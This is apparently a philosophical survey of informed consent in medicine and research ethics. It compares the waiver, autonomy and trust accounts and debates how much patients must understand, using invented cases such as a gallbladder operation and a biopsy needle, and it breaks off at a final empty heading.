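Clapp has done observational research in surgical clinics and intensive care units. UNC Bioethics' *Highlights from the Joint Center for Bioethics and Department of Surgery Talk* (2026) reports his view that clinicians often use terms such as "decisions", "values" and "preferences" differently from how bioethicists intended, and that the language of bioethics itself makes the effects harder to detect. To take an invented example, a surgeon who tells Irene "it's your decision" may mean to respect her, while she hears that he doesn't want to be responsible.

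The journal published fifteen commentaries on the article. Halverson and Schwartz, in *Informed Consent and Comprehension after the Pragmatic Turn*, support the article with their own research. Halverson studied genetic counsellors, who often begin by explaining that the body consists of trillions of cells, that each cell has a nucleus, and that the nucleus usually holds 23 pairs of chromosomes. Patients understood little of this, and one said it was all Greek to them. But they told Halverson they appreciated the lesson, and they came to see their counsellors as intelligent, kind and trustworthy. One counsellor said she would probably let a patient consent even if he plainly didn't understand the test, though she would try to explain again.

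Schwartz and colleagues tested people who had just enrolled in a biobank. The enrollees answered an average of six out of eleven true-or-false questions correctly, when guessing would have averaged five and a half. In interviews, participants said they relied on their trust in the institution. They saw themselves as giving a gift, and thought having to pass a test first wouldn't fit that relationship. Halverson and Schwartz conclude that consent can build trust and change people's relationships with each other even when it doesn't improve their knowledge, and that these effects may matter as much ethically as comprehension.

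They are right that the exchange does more than convey facts, but one of their findings suggests that the facts matter more than they acknowledge. Only 8 to 12 per cent of participants knew that the biobank would share their genetic and health information with outsiders. That is far worse than guessing, so most must have believed it would not. Interviewees explained that a trustworthy institution would never share their data, so they trusted the biobank partly because they were wrong about what it would do.

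Frühwein (2025), in *Reframing Language in Bioethics*, is more critical of Clapp and colleagues. She finds their key terms underdefined, wants more use of Austin and Searle, and complains that they give clinicians little practical guidance. She also suggests that the two views may complement each other, since patients need clear descriptions of risks and benefits. That is surely true for Irene, who can't plan her father's care without knowing about the six weeks, however warmly the surgeon speaks to her.

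Manson and O'Neill's account allows for both views. Its norms of accuracy and honesty apply to content, and relevance helps decide which content a patient needs. A patient can agree to a blood test without knowing how many chromosomes she has, so the counsellors could drop most of their lesson, or keep it for patients who enjoy it. The biobank can't make information about data sharing optional, because it needs permission to share. If participants think the biobank won't share their data, their trust doesn't give it permission to do so.

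## What consent waives and why it is required

A biobank needs a donor's permission to share her data because it otherwise has to keep them confidential, and a surgeon needs Irene's permission to operate because he otherwise has to leave her body alone. Manson and O'Neill start from obligations like these, which exist before anyone asks for consent and include not assaulting, detaining or deceiving people and not passing on what they say in confidence. Someone who consents waives, or sets aside, one of these obligations for a particular act and party. If Irene waives the surgeon's obligation not to cut her, it still binds everyone else on the ward, and it binds him again once the operation is over.

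In law, a patient who has consented generally can't sue a surgeon for conduct that would otherwise be battery. Simons quotes Heidi Hurd: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". But American lawyers have not settled whether consent lifts a prohibition that already applies, as Geisinger explains in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?* Earlier Restatements, which are influential summaries of American law, made the lack of consent part of the definition of battery. The third Restatement leaves open whether to define battery that way or treat consent as a defence. Manson and O'Neill's account fits better with a defence, because if battery means touching someone without her consent, a surgeon who has Irene's permission was never under an obligation that she had to lift.

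Chadha, in *Conditional Consent*, distinguishes limiting what one's consent covers from setting a condition on whether one consents at all. If Irene says the surgeon may operate but no students may watch, she waives some of her rights and keeps others. If she says he may operate only if her sister arrives by eight, she waives nothing if her sister is late.

### Why the duty to ask is secondary

The duty to seek consent is secondary because a doctor needs permission only for acts that would otherwise breach an obligation. Suppose a doctor looks across her desk at a patient and notices a mole on his cheek that might be cancerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, looking at it without asking might not violate informed consent. But if she examined his testicles for cancer without asking, she would wrong him seriously, however good her reasons.

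When a patient tells her surgeon that her mother had gallstones, nobody expects her to get her mother's consent first. O'Neill thinks this everyday practice is incompatible with the claim that all acceptable medicine requires informed consent.

Consent also does not justify an act by itself, because it waives one objection and leaves any others in place. If Irene's gallbladder were healthy, or the person operating had never qualified as a surgeon, her consent would not make the operation acceptable. O'Neill calls informed consent "one tip of the ethical iceberg" and thinks that libertarians, who hold that anything is permissible between consenting adults, overlook the rest.

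### A blood test, an operation and a drug trial

What the patient is waiving determines how explicit the consent must be. A nurse who takes Irene's blood needs permission to put a needle in her arm, which Irene can give by rolling up her sleeve, since both of them know what the needle is for. The encyclopedia entry suggests that even if a busy nurse realises that a patient knows very little about blood tests, she doesn't owe him a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle. But she may not hold him down if he refuses, or take advantage of his ignorance. Rolling up her sleeve also doesn't waive Irene's other rights, so the laboratory still can't send her results to her employer.

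Consent to gallbladder surgery must be put into words, because a patient who climbs onto a trolley may think she is going for a scan. A misunderstanding would also harm her much more, since the surgeon removes an organ while she is unconscious and can't stop him. The entry lists several factors that increase the need for robust consent, including the procedure's risk and impact, the privacy of the body part, controversy over the values at stake, and a practitioner who has conflicting interests and little supervision.

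Consent to research is usually more formal than consent to equally intrusive treatment, even when a trial involves only swallowing a new tablet and giving blood. The standard explanation is that research aims at general knowledge rather than at helping the individual. The entry objects that many researchers care deeply about their participants' health, while many clinicians are motivated mainly by money. Some writers appeal instead to the clinician's special duty of loyalty to her patient, which a researcher hardly has towards a participant. But that duty could equally be a reason to demand more consent in ordinary care.

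The waiver account explains the difference better. A doctor normally has to choose the treatment she thinks best for her patient. In a randomised trial she doesn't choose it, and in many trials nobody tells the patient which treatment he is getting. A patient who joins gives up both his doctor's choice of treatment and the right to be told. He can't do that just by holding out his arm, because he couldn't tell from what he sees in the room that he was giving up either.

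A patient gives up much less in a trial that compares two common drugs if his doctor would have been willing to prescribe either. Recent American rules waive the consent requirement for many such studies.

O'Neill also thought that the consent procedure should vary with the risk. In the discussion after her 2003 paper, she opposed requiring the same form for everything, and thought that people who are already having a hard time should not also face paperwork on the scale of a mortgage.

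### The argument from autonomy

The surgeon has to ask Irene instead of deciding for her, even though he knows far more about gallbladders and may be sure that the operation will do her good. Since the 1970s, most bioethicists have said this is because he must respect her autonomy. The encyclopedia entry quotes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who compare an autonomous person following her own plan to an independent government managing its territories. DeGrazia and Millum (2021) say in *Autonomy* that the focus on patient autonomy has transformed medical practice and clinical research.

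The view that consent is required because the decision belongs to the patient is most persuasive when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Concern for her health can't be the reason to respect her refusal, so the reason seems to be her right to make the decision.

James Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, identifies two assumptions behind this answer, both of which O'Neill rejects. The first is that autonomous choices deserve respect for their own sake, and the second is that informed consent procedures are the best way to respect them.

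O'Neill questions the value of autonomy partly because the word has too many meanings. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), she quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's list of what writers have equated with it, which includes dignity, self-knowledge and freedom from obligation. In bioethics it usually means independence, which isn't always admirable. O'Neill once asked a student why she had streaked across Broadway with a group of men, and the student said she felt she had finally proved she was autonomous. O'Neill also writes that the Athenian general Alcibiades was "splendidly autonomous" and betrayed everyone who trusted him. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, agrees that the notion of autonomy common in medical ethics gives no grounds for a duty to respect it.

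O'Neill also points out that consent procedures protect choices that are "timid, conventional, and lacking in individual autonomy" as much as reflective ones. Suppose Irene says yes because her sister told her to and because she has never contradicted a doctor. The surgeon still had to ask, and he would have had to stop if she had said no for equally weak reasons. The procedures also don't make her very independent, since she can only accept or refuse what he offers.

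A defender of autonomy could reply that consent procedures have to protect timid choices in order to protect the others. If surgeons had to ask only reflective patients for consent, somebody, probably the surgeon, would have to decide which patients were reflective. This is a good reason to keep the procedures, but it suggests that they protect a patient's power to decide, however poorly she uses it.

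Other cases support that conclusion. The encyclopedia entry describes a patient who refuses safe and urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. The misunderstanding means his refusal isn't autonomous, but doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. Archard (2008), in *Informed Consent: Autonomy and Self-Ownership*, discusses taking a mouth swab from someone without consent. He denies that a violation of autonomy makes this wrong, since he thinks autonomy merits respect only in "critical life choices", and a person's plan of life almost never depends on a mouth swab.

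Uniacke (2013), in *Respect for Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, thinks O'Neill gives autonomy too small a role. She accepts that a patient can refuse treatment without much reflection, but points out that the refusal still binds the doctor because it is the patient's, whatever the doctor thinks of the reasons for it.

Uniacke's main argument is about choosing between treatments. One of her examples is Mr C, a 58-year-old man with prostate cancer. His specialist recommends several months of hormone treatment before and during radiotherapy, to improve the chance of removing all the cancer. The side effects could include fatigue and memory loss, and Mr C has important commitments that year which he can't postpone. A specialist could be completely honest with him, put no pressure on him, and still serve him badly by taking no interest in those commitments.

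Uniacke concludes that doctors often have to engage with a patient's values and priorities. She is right about Mr C, but his case better explains why doctors should help patients choose well than why they need permission. The specialist would need Mr C's permission even if he had no commitments and didn't much care which treatment he got.

### Assurance against deception and coercion

O'Neill argues instead that informed consent gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. This easily accounts for the timid version of Irene. She may have no real plan of life, but the surgeon must still tell her the truth and may not threaten her. The communicative norms also follow from this account, since a patient who can't understand the surgeon has little protection against being misled.

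A surgeon can also wrong a patient without deceiving or coercing her. Suppose he finishes Irene's operation and then tries an experimental procedure on her while she is still under anaesthetic. He has assaulted her, even if he never lied to her or threatened her, because she waived his obligation only for the operation they discussed. O'Neill's reason for requiring consent therefore works best as part of the waiver account, in which the prohibition on assault explains why the surgeon needed a waiver and the absence of deception and coercion makes the waiver genuine.

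The encyclopedia entry raises two further difficulties. First, if a surgeon explains an operation very well and then discovers that his patient still misunderstands a crucial risk, he should try again, although he has deceived nobody. O'Neill could reply that going ahead once he knows about the mistake would mean taking advantage of it. That seems right, but it stretches the idea of deception. Second, a kidney donor might agree only because her family coerces her. If the surgeon's only duty were not to coerce her himself, he could take the kidney. O'Neill would have to say that he can't rely on a waiver that anyone obtained by coercion, which is plausible but goes beyond his own duty not to coerce.

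A person can also be deceived without losing autonomy. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* gives the example of deceiving someone about how much money is in her bank account when she has no plans to spend it. The lie may not affect any of her choices, but it can still violate her right not to be deceived.

Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, defends some deceptive uses of placebos, arguing that a false belief need not undermine a patient's autonomy if she can pursue her own ends only by holding it. Suppose Irene is in pain after surgery, and a sugar pill relieves it only because her doctor calls it a strong painkiller. On Pugh's argument, the doctor may have helped her do what she wanted, but on O'Neill's, he has deceived her without her agreement. Many bioethicists condemn such placebos, and O'Neill's account explains why more directly than an appeal to autonomy does.

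*Moving from ‘fully’ to ‘appropriately’ informed consent in genomics* makes a broader objection. It argues that a duty to avoid coercion and deception does not fully justify informed consent, and Mr C's case supports this. It also treats coercion and deception as failures to respect autonomy, because they take away patients' control over their lives. This would make autonomy the reason deception is wrong, but the lie about the bank account counts against that.

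### Wilson and Bullock

Wilson accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual appeal to autonomy but thinks her replacement is inadequate. O'Neill bases it on what she calls principled autonomy, an idea she takes from Kant. This means acting on principles of obligation, which must be ones that everyone could adopt. Wilson argues that principled autonomy can't explain why coercion is wrong.

A Kantian can more easily explain why deception is wrong than why coercion is. If everyone lied whenever it suited them, nobody would believe anyone, and lying would stop working. Coercion doesn't obviously defeat itself this way, since threats can still work when they are common.

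This leaves a gap in O'Neill's theory but hardly affects her advice to doctors, who can know that they shouldn't threaten patients without deriving it from Kant. In the 2003 paper, she leaves out the deeper theory and says only that she finds the reasons convincing. But if she can't explain why coercion is wrong, her justification for consent isn't clearly stronger than the one she wants to replace.

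Wilson would base consent on respect for persons as ends in themselves and a liberal commitment to letting people make certain kinds of decisions for themselves. This view protects Irene's timid consent and the misinformed patient's refusal, because each concerns the person's own body. But it needs a separate account of which decisions people are entitled to make. A patient who needs a kidney can't claim the next one just because he freely decided not to wait his turn. According to the encyclopedia entry, if autonomy only means having the final say within some domain, it can't also explain what belongs in that domain.

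Bullock's other objection is that Manson and O'Neill rely on respect for autonomy after all. One way to develop it is to ask why only Irene can waive the surgeon's obligation. If the obligation only protected her from harm, an operation that was good for her might not breach it, and he would not need to ask her to waive it. If it protected her interests more broadly, her sister might be a better judge of those. Irene can waive the obligation even when doing so is foolish, which suggests that it protects her control over her own body. The legal puzzle about battery also suggests this, because a prohibition on touching people *without their consent* already refers to their decision.

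Bullock is right if autonomy means having the final say over one's body, since a waiver requires someone entitled to give it. She is wrong if it means independence or reflective choice, because a dependent and unreflective person can waive a right as well as anyone. O'Neill can therefore keep her criticism of autonomy as independence, but she still needs autonomy in the first sense.

As the encyclopedia entry points out, property rights don't explain why touching some parts of the body is worse than touching others, or why a doctor has to give a patient information before she decides. This would be a problem for Manson and O'Neill if they relied instead on self-ownership, the idea that Irene has rights over her body much as she has rights over her car.

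### The argument from trust

O'Neill also thinks informed consent can help restore trust in medicine, now that patients meet teams of strangers instead of a familiar doctor. Critics of the old relationship argued that patients had trusted their doctors blindly, as small children trust their parents. They held that only patients who understood a proposal and could refuse it had good reason to trust.

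Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, examines a simplified version of the argument from trust, which he reconstructs from O'Neill and several others:

1. People have to trust doctors and medical institutions if they are to seek medical advice, follow it and take part in research.
2. So it is usually wrong to jeopardise that trust.
3. Coercion, deception and other breaches of informed consent seriously jeopardise it.
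4. So the standard requirements of informed consent are justified.

Roache notes in *Why is informed consent important?* that this argument values consent for its consequences. It differs from the claim that a doctor should seek consent in order to honour the trust a patient has already placed in him. That claim has its own problem, because a stranger who touches Irene without permission also wrongs her, although she never trusted him.

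Some evidence supports the first premise. Eyal cites research linking distrust among African-Americans to fewer doctor visits, lower rates of organ donation and less participation in medical studies. He traces the distrust to a history that includes slavery and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Eyal argues that patients can trust doctors too much, as research participants with the therapeutic misconception do, and that losing some of that trust might not be bad. People are also entitled to do some things that reduce trust. For example, a hospital can hire an openly atheist doctor even if bigoted patients then trust it less.

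Eyal's objections to the third premise are more damaging, because some breaches hardly affect trust. Psychologists often deceive students in minor ways during experiments, and the students seem to use medical services as much as anyone else. Consent procedures can even reduce trust, since a patient may trust a surgeon less after he discloses that the operation he recommends could make him rich.

Even if all three premises were true, they would not support the usual consent requirements. Eyal suggests that patients could safely trust doctors without understanding every important risk, if they had easy access to the facts and doctors faced severe penalties for abuse. He adds that trust matters so much only because doctors may not force people to have check-ups and treatment, a rule that already assumes some requirement of consent.

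O'Neill could answer several of these objections by saying that consent makes institutions trustworthy, whether or not people then trust them. Eyal replies that this may do little for patients who avoid doctors out of distrust. A hospital might attract more of them by manipulating them into trusting it. If that would be wrong, it must be wrong for a reason other than its effect on trust, and that reason could support informed consent on its own.

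In his clearest counterexample, a patient has refused a drug that would probably help her, and a nurse could secretly add it to her drip while she sleeps. The drug would leave no trace, and nobody outside the medical team would know. If the nurse did this, public trust would be very unlikely to suffer, but most people would still say that the nurse had done something wrong.

One reply is that somebody will occasionally discover such an act, and people will then suspect that it happens everywhere. Eyal answers that, by the same reasoning, a rational egoist who depends on other people's trust would never cheat, even when he is likely to get away with it, which is plainly false. An older version of the encyclopedia entry, also by Eyal, mentions another possible reply, that an unconditional commitment to patients' rights best inspires trust. That would be a good reason for hospitals to train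 nurses never to make exceptions, but it doesn't explain why the nurse has wronged this patient, and not just the people who might lose trust later. The waiver account does, because the patient refused the drug and so never waived the nurse's obligation to keep it out of her body.

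## How much a patient must understand

To waive a right, a patient has to know something about what she is giving up. Irene knew which organ the surgeon was going to take out but could not name a risk, and philosophers disagree about whether she knew enough. Some ask for a good grasp of the whole decision, and others for little more than knowing what the doctor is about to do. Four invented cases bring out the differences:

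- Ellen, whom Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, borrows from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, is about to have a routine procedure. She has a fair opportunity to learn about it but doesn't want to, and she signs the form unread.
- Miguel, a patient in Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), has advanced lung cancer. His oncologist carefully explains an early trial of an experimental vaccine that will probably not help him, and he happily joins. When she asks a week later whether the risks worry him, he says he's sure it's safe, because she's a doctor.
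- In Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), a man who does not want to become sterile agrees to an operation to remove his prostate. His doctor hasn't told him that it will make him sterile.
- Dougherty also describes a refugee trapped in a shelter after mortar fire. A medic could pull the refugee out now, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers, with a 10 per cent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language. The medic mimes pulling the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

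### From substantial understanding to a basic grasp

Faden and Beauchamp ask the most of patients. They require substantial understanding, which includes knowing the facts that would sway the decision and understanding that one is authorizing something. Miguel, the prostate patient and the refugee all seem to fail this standard, since each lacks a fact that might well have changed their decision.

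Ellen's case is less clear. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can authorize broadly, and in an unusual case could even authorize her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. Ellen may pass if she knows she is doing something like that, but not if she signs because it hasn't occurred to her that anything could go wrong.

Under this standard, it doesn't matter where a patient's knowledge came from, so it fits the case of the surgeon who needs no explanation of her own operation. But it is hard to say which facts a patient must understand. Millum and Bromwich point out that if people had to understand every fact that would sway their decision, nobody could consent to an experimental drug, because some of its risks are still unknown.

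Manson and O'Neill require successful communication. Dougherty takes this to mean that the patient must understand whatever the doctor must disclose, including the procedure's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. On that reading, Miguel's consent fails because he didn't understand the risks his oncologist told him about.

Other passages in Manson and O'Neill's book make Dougherty's reading look too strong. In one, which Dougherty quotes, they say that a patient who understands a disclosure poorly may still reasonably infer that the doctor is trustworthy, since "she is not trying to hide anything". Disclosure can therefore be useful even when it fails to inform. In another, which Millum and Bromwich quote, they describe consent as permission for limited action. A patient can give that permission without understanding everything the doctor had a duty to say. Dougherty is right that, for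 Manson and O'Neill, a doctor hasn't informed a patient who can't follow the disclosure, but that doesn't mean every such failure cancels the patient's permission.

Miller and Wertheimer think that how much a patient must understand depends on what is at stake. Under their 2011 "fair transaction" model, consent to research is valid if researchers treat people fairly as they make a decision based on their own preferences and values. PRIM&R, an American research-ethics organisation, explains the model with two trials for depression. In one, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Some patients believe, despite a clear explanation, that a doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think their consent is valid and that turning them away would be disrespectful. In the other trial, some patients get a placebo.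 A patient with the same false belief could unknowingly risk going untreated, so Miller and Wertheimer think the mistake invalidates consent.

Ellen's consent is valid under this model because her procedure is routine and she had a chance to learn about it. Miguel's probably isn't, since an early trial could leave him worse off than ordinary care. Miller and Wertheimer also want to be fair to researchers, who would have to spend a lot of time and money to test every participant's understanding in a low-risk study.

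In the PRIM&R piece, a friend of Wertheimer's doubts that the level of risk should decide whether people need to know they are in research. Jansen raises a related problem by moving Ellen's case to a trial. Suppose a researcher shouldn't enrol Ellen because he knows she has chosen to stay uninformed. The model doesn't easily explain why, since she had the same fair opportunity as before. Miller and Wertheimer could answer that fairness requires more than an opportunity when a trial is dangerous. For a harmless trial, they would have to say that he may enrol her, which doesn't seem absurd.

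Gopal Sreenivasan asks for much less. In a 2003 article in the *Lancet*, he argued that research participants need only understand what it means to consent and, in basic terms, what they will undergo, such as injections. Researchers should still try to explain the rest, but consent can be valid even if participants don't understand it. He relied partly on independent review. If reliable reviewers have judged that a trial's risks are worth its direct benefits to participants, he saw no reason to treat an ignorant decision to join differently from an ignorant decision not to join.

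Tom Walker, whom Dougherty quotes, reached a similar position in 2012 by asking under which descriptions an act would be wrong without specific consent. Irene has to understand that her surgeon will remove her gallbladder, because he needs her specific consent to do that. He doesn't need specific consent to use metal clips.

By these standards Miguel and the refugee understand enough, and so does Ellen if she knows what the procedure is. The prostate patient's case is harder to judge. He seems to have had a basic grasp, because he knew which organ the surgeon would remove. But Walker could say that the surgeon was also sterilising him, and that sterilising someone without specific consent is clearly wrong. A basic grasp may therefore require knowing more than the name of the operation.

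### Three things to understand

Millum and Bromwich give the most precise version of the minimal view. A person who gives valid consent must understand three things:

1. that she is giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what she is being asked to consent to.

Without the first two, nobody could tell whether a patient was consenting. The third is harder to specify, because even a blood test has endlessly many true descriptions. Millum and Bromwich choose the description that shows how consent will change the patient's and the doctor's rights. If a patient thinks a doctor who asks to "draw" his blood wants to sketch it, his agreement doesn't permit her to use a needle.

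They test this on a case they call Big Needle. Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a small piece of muscle from Vincent's arm with a gun needle, which is much wider than the hypodermic needle used in blood tests. The form describes the needle accurately, and she offers to let Vincent look at the equipment, but he doesn't look. He is imagining a hypodermic needle, and he would refuse if he knew how wide the real one was. She asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm, and he agrees.

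What Vincent pictured doesn't settle what he agreed to. If a friend texts him that she is waiting outside in her car, and he expects a red Corvette but finds a white Mini, she has still told him where she is. The dictionary doesn't settle it either, because a gramophone needle is a needle too. Millum and Bromwich borrow Grice's idea that people use the context to work out what a speaker means. Vincent's consent covers the overlap between what Dr Al-Bishi meant by "needle" and what he took her to mean:

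| What Vincent took "needle" to mean | What Dr Al-Bishi meant | What she may put in his arm |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | A gun needle |
| A hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A hypodermic needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

Vincent has permitted only the needles that she meant and that he also thought she was asking about.

She uses the gun needle in all three versions, but he has permitted this only in the first. His consent there is valid, even though he would have refused if he had known more about what he was consenting to. In the other two, she goes ahead without valid consent, although she has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

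The account is clear in principle but difficult to apply, because Vincent himself may not know which version of the case he is in. He was imagining a hypodermic needle, but that doesn't show whether he was agreeing to that kind of needle or to whatever needle a biopsy requires. Dr Al-Bishi could find out by asking whether a much wider needle would be all right, but if she is going to ask that, she might as well show him the needle.

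### Why doctors must say more than patients must understand

Even if patients need to understand little, doctors still have to tell them a lot. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) explains why with an example of two researchers testing the same drug. The first knows of risks A and B, discloses both, and says there may be others. The second also knows of risk C but gives the participant only the same information as the first. The two participants understand this information equally well and agree to take the drug, but only the first participant's consent seems valid.

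The participants' understanding is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The second researcher, unlike the first, used her knowledge to steer the decision. Bromwich and Millum call this illegitimate control, and think it takes the decision away from the participant much as a threat would. They think the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent such control.

In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The physician who got consent from most of them described the injection as a skin test for immunity and said that a lump would form and then disappear. The researchers left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause needless anxiety. Even if they meant well, they withheld the fact most likely to make the patients refuse, and so made the decision for them.

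In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the participant's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. These conditions limit what she must disclose. If beards make Miguel extremely anxious and nobody mentions that the lead researcher has one, his consent is still valid, because nobody had reason to think it mattered. If a researcher conceals a risk that a participant already knows about, she wrongs him by trying to control his decision, but his consent is still valid because the attempt fails.

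Dougherty objects that doctors can fail to disclose things without controlling anyone. He imagines a researcher who never hands out information sheets because he believes nobody reads them. The researcher has neglected his duty, but he isn't trying to steer people into the study. The objection seems right. If the prostate patient's doctor had forgotten to mention sterility, the patient's consent would be no better than if the doctor had kept quiet on purpose.

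### Disclosure and understanding as separate conditions

Dougherty starts instead from the doctor's duty to help the patient decide. If she breaches that duty, and the patient agrees because of the breach, she can't justify the operation by pointing to his agreement. This principle applies to forgetful doctors as well as manipulative ones, but it doesn't require them to know what nobody could have known. A researcher who gave someone a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who gave it in 2000, knowing the dangers, did have that duty.

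Some duties to disclose do not affect consent. Dougherty compares two dinner guests, a politician who illegally concealed that a foundation had donated to her and an acquaintance who belongs to that foundation. Their host would have invited neither if he had known about their links to it. The politician has broken a rule, but she is no more a trespasser than the acquaintance, because the rule exists to inform the public, not to help people choose their guests. Some disclosures in medicine also exist to keep institutions open to scrutiny, and a patient who misses one of those can still consent.

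Dougherty also has a separate condition about what the patient understands. She needs a basic grasp of the act, though he is tentative about this because people seem able to consent to a surprise. She also needs to know its major risks and benefits and the alternatives. He supports this second requirement with the case of the refugee. The medic explained as much as anyone could and so breached no duty, and the refugee knew what it meant to be moved. But Dougherty denies that the refugee's thumbs-up was valid consent. He thinks the medic has to do what is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious, although a thumbs-down might still have made the move harder to justify.

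Millum and Bromwich would presumably accept the thumbs-up as consent, and say that a medic who chose badly had breached a duty of care. The two views would often lead the medic to do the same thing. They differ more over what the medic could say afterwards. If the refugee ended up paralysed, "you agreed to it" would be a poor answer, and Dougherty's view can explain why.

He then limits the understanding condition with two principles, each of which holds for some facts but not all:

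- **Voluntary ignorance:** if the doctor has done her duty to disclose a fact and the patient chooses not to learn it, his ignorance doesn't invalidate his consent.
- **Assumed risk:** if she has done her duty and he tries to understand but can't, he may go ahead at his own risk.

The first principle covers both Ellen and Dawn, an asthmatic in an example from Bromwich and Millum. Dawn gets bored with a readable consent form after two minutes, goes back to the television, and tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward.

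The second principle is less obvious, because it's hard to see how anyone could accept a risk she doesn't understand. A new scuba diver who has never heard of water pressure, for example, can't accept its dangers. Dougherty answers that a patient can know roughly how likely and how bad the side effects are without understanding what they are. The refugee can't accept the risk even in this way, not knowing that there is a serious risk or another option.

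On Dougherty's view, Irene needed to know that serious complications sometimes happen and that she could keep her gallbladder, but she didn't need to be able to list fourteen complications. By rushing through the risks, the surgeon may have breached his duty to help her decide. But if she would have agreed just as readily after a better explanation, his haste isn't why she consented, so it doesn't invalidate her consent.

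### Sreenivasan's dilemma

Sreenivasan has since offered a different argument against requiring patients to understand what their doctors disclose. He gave it in a talk, the University of Oxford's *Waiver or Understanding*, as a dilemma about two claims that many people accept:

1. Consent is valid only if the patient understands the standard disclosure.
2. A patient may decline the disclosure and still consent.

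A patient who declines to hear something will usually not understand it. So if the first claim is true, declining makes consent impossible, and the second claim is false.

Some people have good reasons to decline information. Sreenivasan gives the example of a dying patient who has decided to join a trial that is her last chance of an effective treatment. She asks not to hear the details of the risks because she fears they will scare her off. Others care about different things from the people who write the forms. In a survey he cites on biobank consent, 95 per cent of ethics-board members thought it very important to hear about the right to withdraw, compared with 58 per cent of research subjects.

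Most defenders of the first claim appeal to autonomy, but Sreenivasan argues that autonomy supports the second. A patient who decides what to hear controls the conditions of her own decision. Her choice can also be well informed, because she can know that a trial has risks without knowing what they are. If researchers exclude her unless she listens, they can hardly claim to respect her autonomy, so autonomy can't also be the reason she has to understand. For people who don't care about autonomy, he adds a practical argument. Standard disclosures usually contain too much for any particular person, and letting people decline parts of them is an easy way to correct this.

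One reply is to limit what a patient may decline. Sreenivasan accepts that the two claims don't contradict each other if they apply to different parts of the disclosure. On Dougherty's view, for example, a patient may decline the details of the side effects but can't consent without knowing that major risks exist. However, this reply makes most of a standard consent form optional, which is close to what Sreenivasan wanted to show.

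Faden and Beauchamp could reply that a patient who declines the details is authorizing something broader that she does understand, such as "the operation, with whatever risks you think are worth taking". On this view, she must still understand what she means to authorize, but not everything written on the form.

A simpler reply is that a patient must understand the disclosure unless she knowingly declines it. Autonomy can support both parts of this rule, since people have an interest in getting information and in deciding when they have had enough. Sreenivasan could fairly say that understanding is then no longer a necessary condition. But the rule still applies to everyone who hasn't declined the disclosure, including Miguel, the prostate patient and Irene. The dilemma defeats a requirement with no exceptions but does little to weaken the case for this one.

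### Trials that break the usual rules

Pinto, in *When understanding fails* (2025), thinks the minimal accounts are wrong about some vaccine trials during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the dose-escalation trials he describes, researchers gave increasing doses until participants became ill. In others, people who got a placebo could not take a real vaccine later, because that would have spoiled the results. He argues that participants had to understand these facts to consent, and that a good opportunity to learn them was not enough.

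His explanation is that people bring expectations from ordinary medicine. They expect a doctor to choose a dose that is good for them, and not to keep them from getting a vaccine that works. He thinks a participant must understand when a request for consent departs from the norms of the medical practice she knows. This view also gives the PRIM&R writer a reason to insist that people know they are in research even when the risk is low.

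Millum and Bromwich could accept part of this. They hold that a patient who agrees to let a nurse "draw blood" hasn't agreed to lose two pints, because usual practice supplies the terms left unstated. Likewise, a participant who takes "a vaccine" to mean a normal dose may not have permitted a much larger one. The placebo rule is harder for them to accept, since giving up a later vaccine doesn't change what anyone does to her body that day.

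Under Pinto's condition, people who have seldom seen a doctor might need to understand less than experienced patients, because they know fewer medical norms that a trial could violate. To avoid this awkward result, it would be safer to ask which norms a participant is entitled to rely on, whether or not she already knows them.

### Understanding as an ability

Following Wittgenstein, Bair (2026) argues in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* that understanding is an ability, which people demonstrate by using it. Saying that Irene understands the risk to her bile duct means that she can do things such as explain it to her sister or ask a sensible question about it. Bair thinks hospitals instead treat understanding as a private mental state that information produces, and so they check for it by asking patients whether they have understood.

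Bair concludes that hospitals should judge consent by what patients can demonstrate rather than by how complete the disclosure was, and should use teach-back as standard. Bair also recommends that forms be readable and ask patients questions, and that ordinary consent become more like a formal capacity assessment, in which a clinician asks the patient to show that she can use the information.

He is right that "Do you understand?" is a poor test, but his claim that the theory explains why teach-back works better than readable forms is less convincing. Teach-back's advantage is not very consistent, since the largest trial of repeat-back found only a small gain and some rewritten forms have done better. Where teach-back does help, a simpler explanation is that it lets the doctor hear the patient's mistakes and correct them, which would work whichever theory of understanding is correct.

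People can also have an ability and fail to show it. A frightened patient, for example, may be unable to explain a risk that she has weighed sensibly. This matters most for Bair's last proposal, because a patient who lacks capacity can lose the right to decide for herself. A clinician who treats a weak explanation as a sign of incapacity could take the decision away from someone who only needed more time.

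Bair's account leaves open how much a patient must be able to do. Millum and Bromwich would accept that Irene understands enough if she can say that the surgeon is asking to remove her gallbladder and that she can refuse. Faden and Beauchamp would require much more of her.

### What a failed test shows

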